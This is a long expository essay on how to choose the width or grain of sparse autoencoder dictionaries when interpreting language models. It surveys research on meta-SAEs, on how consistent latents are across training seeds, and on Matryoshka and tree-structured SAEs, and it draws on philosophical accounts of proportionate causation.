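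The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. It breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

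In each case the parts are broader than the latent they make up. If Leask and colleagues are right, narrow latents are compounds, not the real features that broad latents summarize, and their parts look much like the entries of a smaller dictionary. They tested this similarity by replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of comparable size and retraining the encoder. The meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. This fits Till's hypothesis that wide SAEs use much of their capacity on common combinations.

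They also tested whether the decompositions make sense. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of the latents and the meta-latents. Then, given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent, it had to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options described latents picked at random, so getting the general topic right was usually enough. For example, "German" and "scientist" are enough to distinguish a latent for Einstein from latents for rugby and Android, but not from one for Max Planck. The test shows that the meta-latents are intelligible and relevant, but not whether they describe the latent completely.

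The other 45% of the variance may contain what is specific to Einstein. A more basic doubt is that a meta-SAE would decompose the Einstein latent in the same way even if the model had an Einstein feature of its own. If Bricken and colleagues are right about similar features, that feature would lie close to the model's features for physicists and for Germans. Testing whether the Einstein latent affects the model's output beyond the joint effect of its parts would distinguish such a feature from a combination of others. Shi and colleagues object that the meta-SAE only rebuilds decoder weights, with no test on activations or interventions.

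In an informal experiment that preceded the paper, researchers did try interventions on three city names. They removed three of the meta-latents in GPT-2's Tokyo latent and added one from its Paris latent. The model then favoured French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, while still placing it in Japan. This is encouraging because swapping the whole latents changed all these attributes together. However, the researchers could also make the model place Tokyo in France with a meta-latent for words containing "-us", and they had no satisfying explanation of why that worked.

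Even if the parts are real, nothing shows that they are atomic. The researchers chose the meta-SAE's dictionary size of 2,304, and another size could well give different parts. So the problem of choosing a dictionary size applies to the meta-SAE too.

### Different seeds, different latents

The third condition was uniqueness. A canonical set should not depend on the seed, the number that determines the random weights at the start of training. As a control for stitching, Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 3,072 latents, according to Shi and colleagues. By Leask and colleagues' 0.7 threshold, 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other.

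Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents one to one, maximizing total similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and only 30% did for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

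Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. After nine runs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned to it in a second run, with a similarity of 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text.

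The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mainly used different kinds of SAE. Leask and colleagues used small SAEs of the older kind, which penalizes activations. Paulo and Belrose mainly used the later TopK design, which keeps only the k largest activations, and they confirmed that the older kind agrees better across seeds. They also found that agreement falls as the dictionary gets wider. This counts against the idea that wider dictionaries approach one true list of features, since we would then expect independent runs to converge. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses. A less damaging reading is that the model has far more rare features than the dictionary has latents. Two runs could then each pick up a different selection of those features, and every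 latent in both could be genuine.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one run reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The latents of an older kind of SAE, with about the same number active, reappeared much more consistently, at 81% and 0.3%, but that SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Even after longer training, on ten billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

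The unstable latents matter less to the model than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, because they fire less often, and removing them still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. They also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. To show how this can happen, they generated toy data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run. The runs found roughly the same plane but divided it into different latents. If unstable latents in language models are like this, the region is a better candidate for something the model has than any of the latents inside it.

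Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful about uniqueness. They adapt a theorem from sparse coding under which a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if three conditions hold: it reproduces the data exactly with at most k active entries at a time, no two different combinations of k entries give the same vector, and the data contain enough combinations. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs of the older kind. The other two groups found the opposite ranking in language models, where nobody can match the dictionary to a known number of features.

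Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80 between the matched latents of different TopK runs on a language model's activations. They take this as a sign that consistency is achievable. But half of the dictionary could fail the 0.7 threshold and the average could still be 0.80, for example if half of the latents matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6.

### Whether the model could still have canonical units

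When independent runs disagree, they can't all have recovered the same true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in defining what would make an SAE's results reproducible. Such disagreement shows a limitation of the method and is no reason to think that true features don't exist. Leask and colleagues accept this, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

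Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the evidence on SAEs supports the existence of such units. They assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a fixed list, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any shorter list that describes the same representations exactly must use at least 2K entries for some representations.

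In their example, a person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word on most days. But to describe a tree standing alone, the person needs both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for tree and sidewalk. This favors keeping the separate words.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every atom. With the right sparsity, they recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries recover the same atoms plus the next most common ones. This result is compatible with the incentive to learn combinations because the two assume different training rules. When training penalizes activations, an SAE reduces the penalty each time it merges two features into one latent. Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of active latents at the true number of atoms in use, and merging gains nothing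 below that cap.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches at all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. They also found broad latents that disappeared at intermediate sizes and reappeared at larger ones.

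This is the best evidence that a common core persists as dictionaries grow, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each width just divides the activations in its own way. But about 30% of the smaller dictionary's latents did not persist. Embeddings of whole texts may also behave differently from a language model's activations for single tokens, which the other studies examined. And the theorems assume that atoms exist, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Together, the studies support the claim that no width tried so far gives a canonical set for a language model, but not the stronger claim that no width could, or that the model has no such set.

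### Choosing a width for the task

The practical advice of Leask and colleagues doesn't depend on how that question is answered, because researchers have to pick some width now and might as well pick one that works. But Leask and colleagues concede that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task. Trial and error is a reasonable substitute when the task has a score, such as accuracy in classifying text, and in their own trials the best width varied from one dataset to another. It helps less when the task is to explain something. A researcher who wants to know why a model continued a base64 string can cite the one broad latent or the three narrow ones, and has no accuracy score for deciding which explanation is better.

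Fixing the task may still leave more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of a given kind. Many different parts of one network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible accounts of the computation passed the field's causal tests. Having several explanations is harmless when they answer different questions, but these all answered the same one. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts the behaviour and lets people control it. By that standard, several widths could suit a task equally well. It is unknown whether the result carries over from tiny networks to dictionaries of latents.

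Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, accept that SAE features are not a unique decomposition and suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The researcher states precisely what needs explaining, proposes a unit, and then checks the neighbouring levels to see whether that unit is sufficient. Someone who proposes the broad base64 latent would check whether the three narrower ones predict anything about the continuation that the broad one does not. This is better than trying widths until one seems to work, because it can show that the first choice was wrong.

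The advice to choose a width is limited because a width applies to every latent at once. Suppose we want to explain why Claude 3 Sonnet named a particular London borough in answer to a geography question. The borough is rare enough that only a very large dictionary is likely to have a latent for it. In the same dictionary, a broad latent for geographical questions may have split into dozens of narrower ones. The explanation needs a fine latent for the borough and a coarse one for geographical questions, but widening a dictionary both adds coverage and splits latents, so there may be no width that supplies both. Stitching suggests a way around this, since it can combine latents from dictionaries of different sizes in one reconstruction.

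## The view that one dictionary should hold every level

Stitching combines dictionaries after training. A researcher who wants one latent for a London borough and another for geography questions could instead train a single dictionary that keeps both. On this view, choosing a width is hard only because of how researchers train SAEs. The usual loss does not reward a wide dictionary for keeping its broad latents. With a better loss, widening a dictionary would only add detail. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They regard splitting and absorption (where a narrow latent takes over some of a broad latent's cases) as "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and offer a different objective. They call an SAE trained this way a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls.

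### How nesting protects broad latents

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but its latents come in a fixed order. The researcher picks a set M of increasing sizes, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. The first m latents form a *prefix*, and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from that prefix alone. Training minimises the sum of the errors of all the prefixes:

L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux, summing over every m in M

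The last term only helps to keep latents from going dead. This version needs no sparsity penalty because it uses BatchTopK, which keeps the K × B largest activations in a batch of B tokens, so each token has K active latents on average. In versions that do penalise activations, the penalty also applies to every prefix.

The encoder runs only once, and all the prefixes share its activations. A broad latent that is active in the small prefix must therefore also be active in the full dictionary.

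In the invented base64 example from earlier, the shared part has length 4 and the perpendicular part, which is reversed for digits, has length 3. An ordinary SAE does best with only a letter latent and a digit latent, even if it has room for a third. The best arrangement can change if the first latent must also reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose letters and digits are equally common. If the letter latent comes first, it reconstructs letters perfectly but leaves a squared error of 25 on digits, so the total loss averages 12.5 + 7.5λ per token. If a base64 latent comes first and the other two latents supply corrections, the prefix has an error of 9 on every token, and the total loss is 9 + 11λ. The arrangement with the base64 latent has the lower loss for any λ below 1. Its first latent is already active on every base64 token, so the later ones only need to add the perpendicular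 part.

### Results at a fixed width

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each a direction, and let a child occur only when its parent did. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents did not activate when one of their children was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered both parents and children, with directions close to the true ones. This shows that the objective can recover a hierarchy when one exists. However, the setup made the task easier by using two numbers that nobody knows for a language model. The SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and its training targeted the true average number of active features.

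The second experiment used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on Lily or Sue, because each name now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still fired on both.

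Bussmann and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The full dictionary had 65,536 latents, with smaller prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. They compared it with other designs, including an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. One test checked whether latents for a word's first letter fire where they should. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on this test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and BatchTopK needed three.

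The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, since an ordinary SAE can split latents whenever that lowers its error. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

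Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on small models trained on board games, where researchers can compare latents with the actual state of the board. The Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the other designs, and slightly worse when many latents were active. This may be because facts such as which piece stands on which square have little hierarchy for an ordinary SAE to damage. The clearest gains for Matryoshka SAEs come from tests built around broad properties like first letters, so they do not show a general improvement in finding a model's features.

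In an appendix, Bussmann and colleagues test whether the prefixes of one Matryoshka SAE could replace a set of separate dictionaries. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and five prefixes, and five BatchTopK SAEs that matched the prefixes in width and L0. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance, and their advantage in preserving the model's predictions was largest over the short prefixes. A researcher who needs only a small dictionary would therefore do better to train one separately.

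In this comparison, the first 2,304 latents are about 6% of the dictionary but supply 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token. The other 34,560 supply the remaining ten. A nested dictionary thus describes a token mostly with its early latents and adds a few details with the later ones.

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE overlap less than those of an ordinary SAE. A meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latent directions of the widest BatchTopK SAE, compared with 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. Many of the Matryoshka latents still look like compounds, though.

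### Mixed latents in the smallest prefixes

A short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, and a latent in a narrow SAE can mix a parent feature with its child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on data with a parent feature and a child feature. The parent occurred in a quarter of the inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would have pointed along the parent's direction alone, but it also included about a quarter as much of the child's, because this lowered the average squared error. They call this *hedging*. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent it, because the child never occurred without the parent, so the mixed latent fired no more often than a pure one would have.

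Hedging did not appear in the base64 example because letters and digits were equally common and their specific parts cancelled out. If letters were four times as common as digits, the first latent would minimise its own error by pointing about 32 degrees away from the shared direction, towards the letter direction, which is 37 degrees from it. The latent would activate at 5.0 on letters and 1.8 on digits, so a researcher would probably label it a letter latent. *HiPACE* (2026), an analysis of absorption, makes a similar point about its own idealised model. The argument that the smallest prefix learns the parent holds only with an added assumption, such as symmetry.

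Hedging also occurs in SAEs for language models. Chanin and colleagues measured it by adding latents to a trained SAE, training it further, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was still present at a width of 65,536 and was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below. The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 latents, well within that range.

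Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so they weighted each prefix's loss to try to cancel the errors. A weight of zero on all the smaller prefixes gives an ordinary SAE, and equal weights give a standard Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the small prefix recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each prefix at about three quarters of the next larger one gave better results than either extreme on several tests. Heavier weights on the small prefixes worked better on one test, which involves removing a misleading cue from a classifier. They doubt that any single weight can balance the two errors for every latent.

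### Designs that link parents to children

A Matryoshka SAE keeps broad and narrow latents in one list but does not record which belong together. Researchers usually infer this from activations, treating one latent as the parent of another if it is active nearly whenever the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that this method produces false parents. In one of their SAEs, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Another latent fired on 20% of tokens with no apparent meaning, so it counted as a parent of most of the latents they could interpret.

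They also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the direction of the child's concept, which comes from a linear probe trained to detect the cases where the child latent fires. The time latent fails this test as a parent of the political latent.

The Tree SAE assigns each narrow latent to a parent and allows it to be active only when the parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the broad latents must reconstruct the activation without the narrow ones. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, the Tree SAE roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, reconstructed activations better, and found many more pairs that met both requirements.

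The tree is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem. The design forces a parent to be active whenever its child is, so that pattern is not evidence about the model. Training also moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly, so the number of children a parent gets depends partly on where the reconstruction error is. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in the tree still fail their second requirement, and that the rigid structure leaves many latents dead.

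Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, link the levels differently. They train four SAEs together on Gemma-2-2B, ranging in size from 2,048 to 16,384 latents. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation with about 50 active latents. An extra loss term pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's contributions, and training sometimes swaps one for the other. The largest SAE scored 0.92 for avoiding absorption, compared with 0.84 for one trained separately, and explained nearly the same amount of variance.

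In a Matryoshka SAE, a digit latent adds something to a base64 latent, whereas in the design of Luo and colleagues it belongs to a second, complete description of the same activation. A researcher can therefore switch from coarse to fine without counting anything twice. This fits the idea of choosing a grain rather well, but the hierarchy is imperfect here too. The method leaves a fifth of the candidate children without a parent, because some latents may not belong in a hierarchy, and a child can fire when its parent does not. Luo and colleagues don't know whether such mismatches are a limitation of the method or a sign that some of the model's activations are not hierarchical.

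Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, found that building a hierarchy of concepts into an SAE improved reconstruction. However, hierarchical designs don't always preserve broad latents. The method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects latents one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left over. When Cao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, it had the best reconstruction of the designs tested but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary SAE.

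Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared several such designs on images. They required, among other things, that a parent be active whenever its child is and that the two activations rise together. Absorption still damaged the hierarchies, sometimes in a soft form where the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. A test that only checks whether the parent is active would miss this.

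### Penalising overlap instead of adding levels

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to protect broad latents without using levels. They attribute splitting and absorption to the usual objective, which considers one token at a time. They instead compute the L2 norm of each latent's activations across a whole batch. They then pair each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar and penalise the sum of the two norms. The penalty is large when the directions are similar and zero when they are perpendicular.

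Suppose 100 tokens share a part of length 4, and ten of them also have a perpendicular part of length 3. If a narrow latent takes over those ten tokens entirely, the total activation falls from 430 to 410, so an ordinary sparsity penalty favours the takeover. But the square roots of each latent's summed squared activations add up to 49.5 without the takeover and 53.8 with it. The weighting widens this gap, because without the takeover the two directions are perpendicular and the weighted penalty is zero. The penalty does not always discourage takeover, but the condition under which it does held in 88% of the absorption cases that Jin and colleagues checked.

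They compared the method with three others on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 100. One of these, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how active the latents are. The table gives averages over five runs. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest neighbour. The last column shows how well the model's predictions are preserved when it runs on the reconstruction, where 1 would be perfect.

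| Design | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Overlap | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

Matryoshka SAEs still have the least absorption but are slightly less accurate. The ordinary SAE hardly splits the first letters at all, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found three latents per letter at an L0 of 40. The difference in training text does not seem to explain this, since Jin and colleagues found 1.15 latents per letter with the same text collection that Bussmann and colleagues used. Some of the splitting attributed to width may therefore come from allowing too few active latents. Absorption also depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model from Alibaba, the ordinary SAE's absorption rate was below 0.01,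 so a better objective could reduce it only slightly.

Till's hypothesis predicts that penalising similar decoder directions will do little harm. Both C2R and OrtSAE cut the overlap by two thirds with almost no effect on the model's predictions, which is much stronger evidence for this than the quick experiment by one of Till's readers. This evidence is not decisive, because Jin and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that left reconstruction intact, and doubling it did some harm. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are fairly close. If Bricken and colleagues are right that a model's true features come in clusters, these are the features a wide dictionary is supposed to find.

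### Choices that remain

Some public SAEs already use nested training. Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of SAE stability. That study used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, at three levels of sparsity. So a researcher using nested SAEs still has to choose a width and an L0.

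The designer also picks the prefixes. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used a smallest prefix of 2,048 latents, while Chanin and colleagues used one of 128 for the same layer. Bussmann and colleagues found that the exact number of prefixes was not critical, but using three worsened absorption and better preserved the model's predictions. Using ten improved absorption slightly but worsened the predictions and made the latents less interpretable. Giving more weight to the full dictionary had much the same effect as using fewer prefixes. The objective replaces one choice of width with several choices about levels, and the language model does not determine them. This is still an improvement, because a poor choice of prefixes does less harm than a width at which the broad latent is missing.

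A latent's place in the order also doesn't tell us how specific it is. A latent gets into a small prefix by reducing the error a lot, which depends on how often it fires and how long a vector it supplies. Suppose a parent feature occurs on 10% of tokens with length 1, and one of its children occurs on 2% of tokens and adds a perpendicular part of length 3. A latent for the parent removes an average squared error of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A latent for the child, pointing along the whole activation, removes 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 from the child's tokens alone. If the prefix has room for only one of them, the more specific latent gets the place. With fixed prefix sizes, the order within a prefix also means nothing, so the first and the two-thousandth latent of the Gemma dictionary are on the same level.

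*SAE++* (2026), which proposes a rival design for models that handle images, points out that every later prefix reuses the early latents, so an error in one carries over into all the later reconstructions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training also doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another run or at another level of sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore hold several levels without being canonical in the sense of Leask and colleagues.

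Even a perfect nested dictionary would not settle which latent to cite in an explanation. On a digit in a base64 string, it would have one active latent for base64 and another for whatever distinguishes digits from letters. Both would be active whether we ask why the model continued with base64 rather than English or why it chose a letter rather than a digit. Similarly, we can know that a patch is both red and scarlet without knowing which colour to cite for Sophie's peck. A nested dictionary does make the question about letters and digits easier to test, because removing the digit latent leaves base64 of no particular kind, which is a suitable contrast. In an ordinary wide dictionary, the digit latent also carries the shared base64 direction, so removing it removes both properties.

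## The view that the behaviour to be explained fixes the right grain

A nested dictionary can have a broad latent and a narrow one active on the same token, and both may affect what the model does next. One way to choose between them is to specify exactly what behaviour needs explaining, then look for the latent it depends on, in a dictionary of any width. Yablo and Woodward choose between red and scarlet in much this way when they explain a pigeon's peck. For SAEs, this implies that no dictionary size is right in general, because we can ask several questions about a single prediction, and answering them may require latents of different breadth.

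### Two tests for a latent

Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be both required for its effect and enough for it. *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, a later paper by Yablo, makes this precise. One candidate cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Redness screens off scarletness from Sophie's peck, because she would also have pecked at a red patch that wasn't scarlet. A proportionate cause must screen off every more specific candidate that contains it, and must not be screened off by any less specific candidate that it contains.

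"Contains" covers two relations here. Yablo counts redness as a part of scarletness, and he also counts each conjunct as a part of a conjunction, so redness is a part of being red and round. The principle therefore applies even if a narrow latent detects a conjunction, such as "the token is *the*, and the subject is algebra". The comparison with red and scarlet inspired this answer to the question of grain, but the answer could still be right if the comparison failed.

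In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) relies mainly on a similar idea, conditional irrelevance. When a coarse variable and a finer one both affect an outcome, the finer one is conditionally irrelevant if changing it makes no difference to the outcome as long as the coarse one keeps its value. For instance, once the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas are fixed, the exact positions of its molecules almost never affect its large-scale behaviour.

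For a dictionary, this means two tests: changing the latent should change the behaviour, and changing which narrower feature is present, with the latent held fixed, should leave the behaviour the same.

The result of the first test depends on what replaces the latent. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) gives an example in which Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so a variable with only those two values predicts her pecking perfectly. Scarlet passes the test only because it was never swapped for crimson, which she would also peck at. Ablating a narrow latent can mislead in the same way. If the latent also carries a direction that its siblings share, as the base64 digit latent does in an ordinary wide dictionary, setting it to zero removes that direction too, which is more like taking the coloured patch away than swapping scarlet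 for crimson. To test a narrow latent properly, a researcher has to replace it with its siblings as well as remove it.

Woodward counts something as a cause if at least some change to it would change the outcome. By that standard, most narrow latents are causes of whatever follows. The two tests are stricter and are meant to find the best latent to cite among those that are causes.

### An example from mathematical prose

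In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of generic nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Their dictionary of 16,384 latents has narrower versions of this latent. One for abstract algebra and topology raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup", one for machine learning raises that of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory raises that of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

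The broad latent also fires on words like "this" and "special" when a noun phrase can follow them. Bricken and colleagues therefore suggest that one can describe such a latent by what it does as well as by what it responds to. The broad latent raises the probability of noun phrases in mathematical text, and "the" is the most common word before them.

They did not publish the probabilities needed to apply the two tests, so the numbers in this table are invented. Each row shows how likely various next words are after a particular word in a particular subject.

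| Current word and subject | Any noun | Any verb | "quotient" | "dataset" | "kernel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", algebra | 81% | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 4% |
| "the", machine learning | 80% | 1% | 0.1% | 6% | 4% |
| "the", field theory | 78% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| "we", any of these subjects | 2% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Suppose a model reading a text about algebra follows the word "the" with "quotient". Someone might first ask why it produced a noun rather than a verb. The broad latent passes both tests as an explanation of this. Changing "the" to "we" turns it off, and the chance of a noun falls from 81% to 2%. While it stays on, changing the text's topic moves that chance by at most three percentage points. The algebra latent fails the first test, because replacing it with the machine learning latent leaves a noun almost exactly as likely.

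Someone else might ask why the model produced "quotient" rather than "dataset". For this question, the broad latent fails the second test, because while it is on, "quotient" can be 60 times as likely as "dataset", equally likely, or one-sixtieth as likely, depending on the subject. The algebra latent passes the first test, because replacing it with either sibling makes "quotient" no more likely than "dataset". A still larger dictionary might split the algebra latent into one for groups and one for rings. If "quotient" were equally likely after both, the algebra latent would still be the right one to cite, however large the dictionary became.

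The online essay *Proportionality*, which summarises Woodward's position, distinguishes two faults, *falsity* and *omission*. Citing the broad latent to explain "quotient" rather than "dataset" is a case of falsity, because it implies that "quotient" would have had the same advantage in a machine learning text. Citing the algebra latent to explain the noun is a case of omission. The algebra latent did help to cause the noun, but the explanation leaves out that "the" would have led to a noun in the other subjects too. Omission is a matter of degree, which suits latents well, since a broad latent that leaves three percentage points unexplained omits very little compared with one that left thirty.

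The answer also depends on which texts are considered. The table covers only mathematical prose. In recipes, "the" presumably leads to a noun too, although the mathematical latent is off. If recipes are included, the mathematical latent fails the first test, and a latent for "the" in any kind of text would do better.

A language model's immediate output is a set of probabilities, so a question about that output has to specify some feature of them. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, explains what this involves in sciences that explain distributions rather than single events. Labour economists, for example, may ask how minimum wages affect the gap between low and middling earners, rather than why one worker earns what she does. For Zhang, a condition explains a distribution when changing the condition changes the relevant feature of the distribution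 across the whole relevant range of backgrounds. Two accounts have the same grain if they answer the same contrastive question, track the same feature and support the same kind of generalisation. In the table, the first question concerns the total probability of nouns compared with verbs, and the second concerns the ratio between two particular nouns. Both are features of the same set of probabilities, but they depend on different latents.

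### A question that falls between latents

The last column of the table shows a harder case. "Kernel" is a technical term in both algebra and machine learning, and in the invented numbers it is common in both but rare in field theory. Suppose the model had continued the algebra text with "kernel", and someone asked why "kernel" was a likely continuation at all. The broad latent fails the second test, because "kernel" is 40 times less likely when the subject is field theory. The algebra latent fails the first test, because the machine learning latent would have made "kernel" just as likely. Latents for groups or rings would fail it for the same reason.

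A latent active in exactly those two subjects, algebra and machine learning, would pass both tests. Some dictionary might contain one, since splits don't always form a tree. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so it is unlikely to group the two subjects unless they share a sizeable part of the activation that field theory lacks. If no dictionary groups them, no single latent at any width is proportionate to this behaviour. A nested dictionary wouldn't help, because it would add broader and narrower latents but not this combination.

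A researcher could define the combination by hand, as "the algebra latent or the machine learning latent", but this makes sufficiency too easy to achieve. Franklin-Hall raises this problem against Woodward with the example of a pigeon that pecks when it sees a red patch or is tickled. Woodward replies that the patch and the tickle are separate variables, since an experimenter can change either without the other, and a blindfold would block only the patch's effect. Joining them into one variable hides these facts, so a good explanation lists them separately.

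The same reasoning applies to the two latents. A paper on algebraic methods in machine learning could activate both, and a researcher can ablate either on its own. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, adds a practical reason to distinguish them. On Woodward's account, explanations are meant to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. A researcher who knew only that one latent or the other was active wouldn't know which to ablate. A better explanation is that the algebra latent was active, and that the machine learning latent would have had the same effect.

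So the right grain for a behaviour may be a short list of latents rather than a single one. *Autonomy generalised*, a philosophical paper that builds on Woodward's, allows for this because it holds that higher-level explanations can be partly autonomous, with some lower-level details mattering and others not. For "kernel", it matters whether the subject is field theory, but not which of the other two subjects it is. This makes the view more flexible, but while the two tests can identify the grain that a behaviour depends on, they can't ensure that any dictionary supplies it.

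### The researcher's purposes and the model's behaviour

People who say that grain is relative may mean either that it depends on what the researcher wants or that it depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. The two claims are easy to confuse, because what someone wants usually determines what they try to explain.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend the first claim. They observe that researchers often treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists, by contrast, study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that one of these levels is the real one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels. According to Williams and colleagues, the most important level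 depends largely on practical goals, and controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may call for different decompositions.

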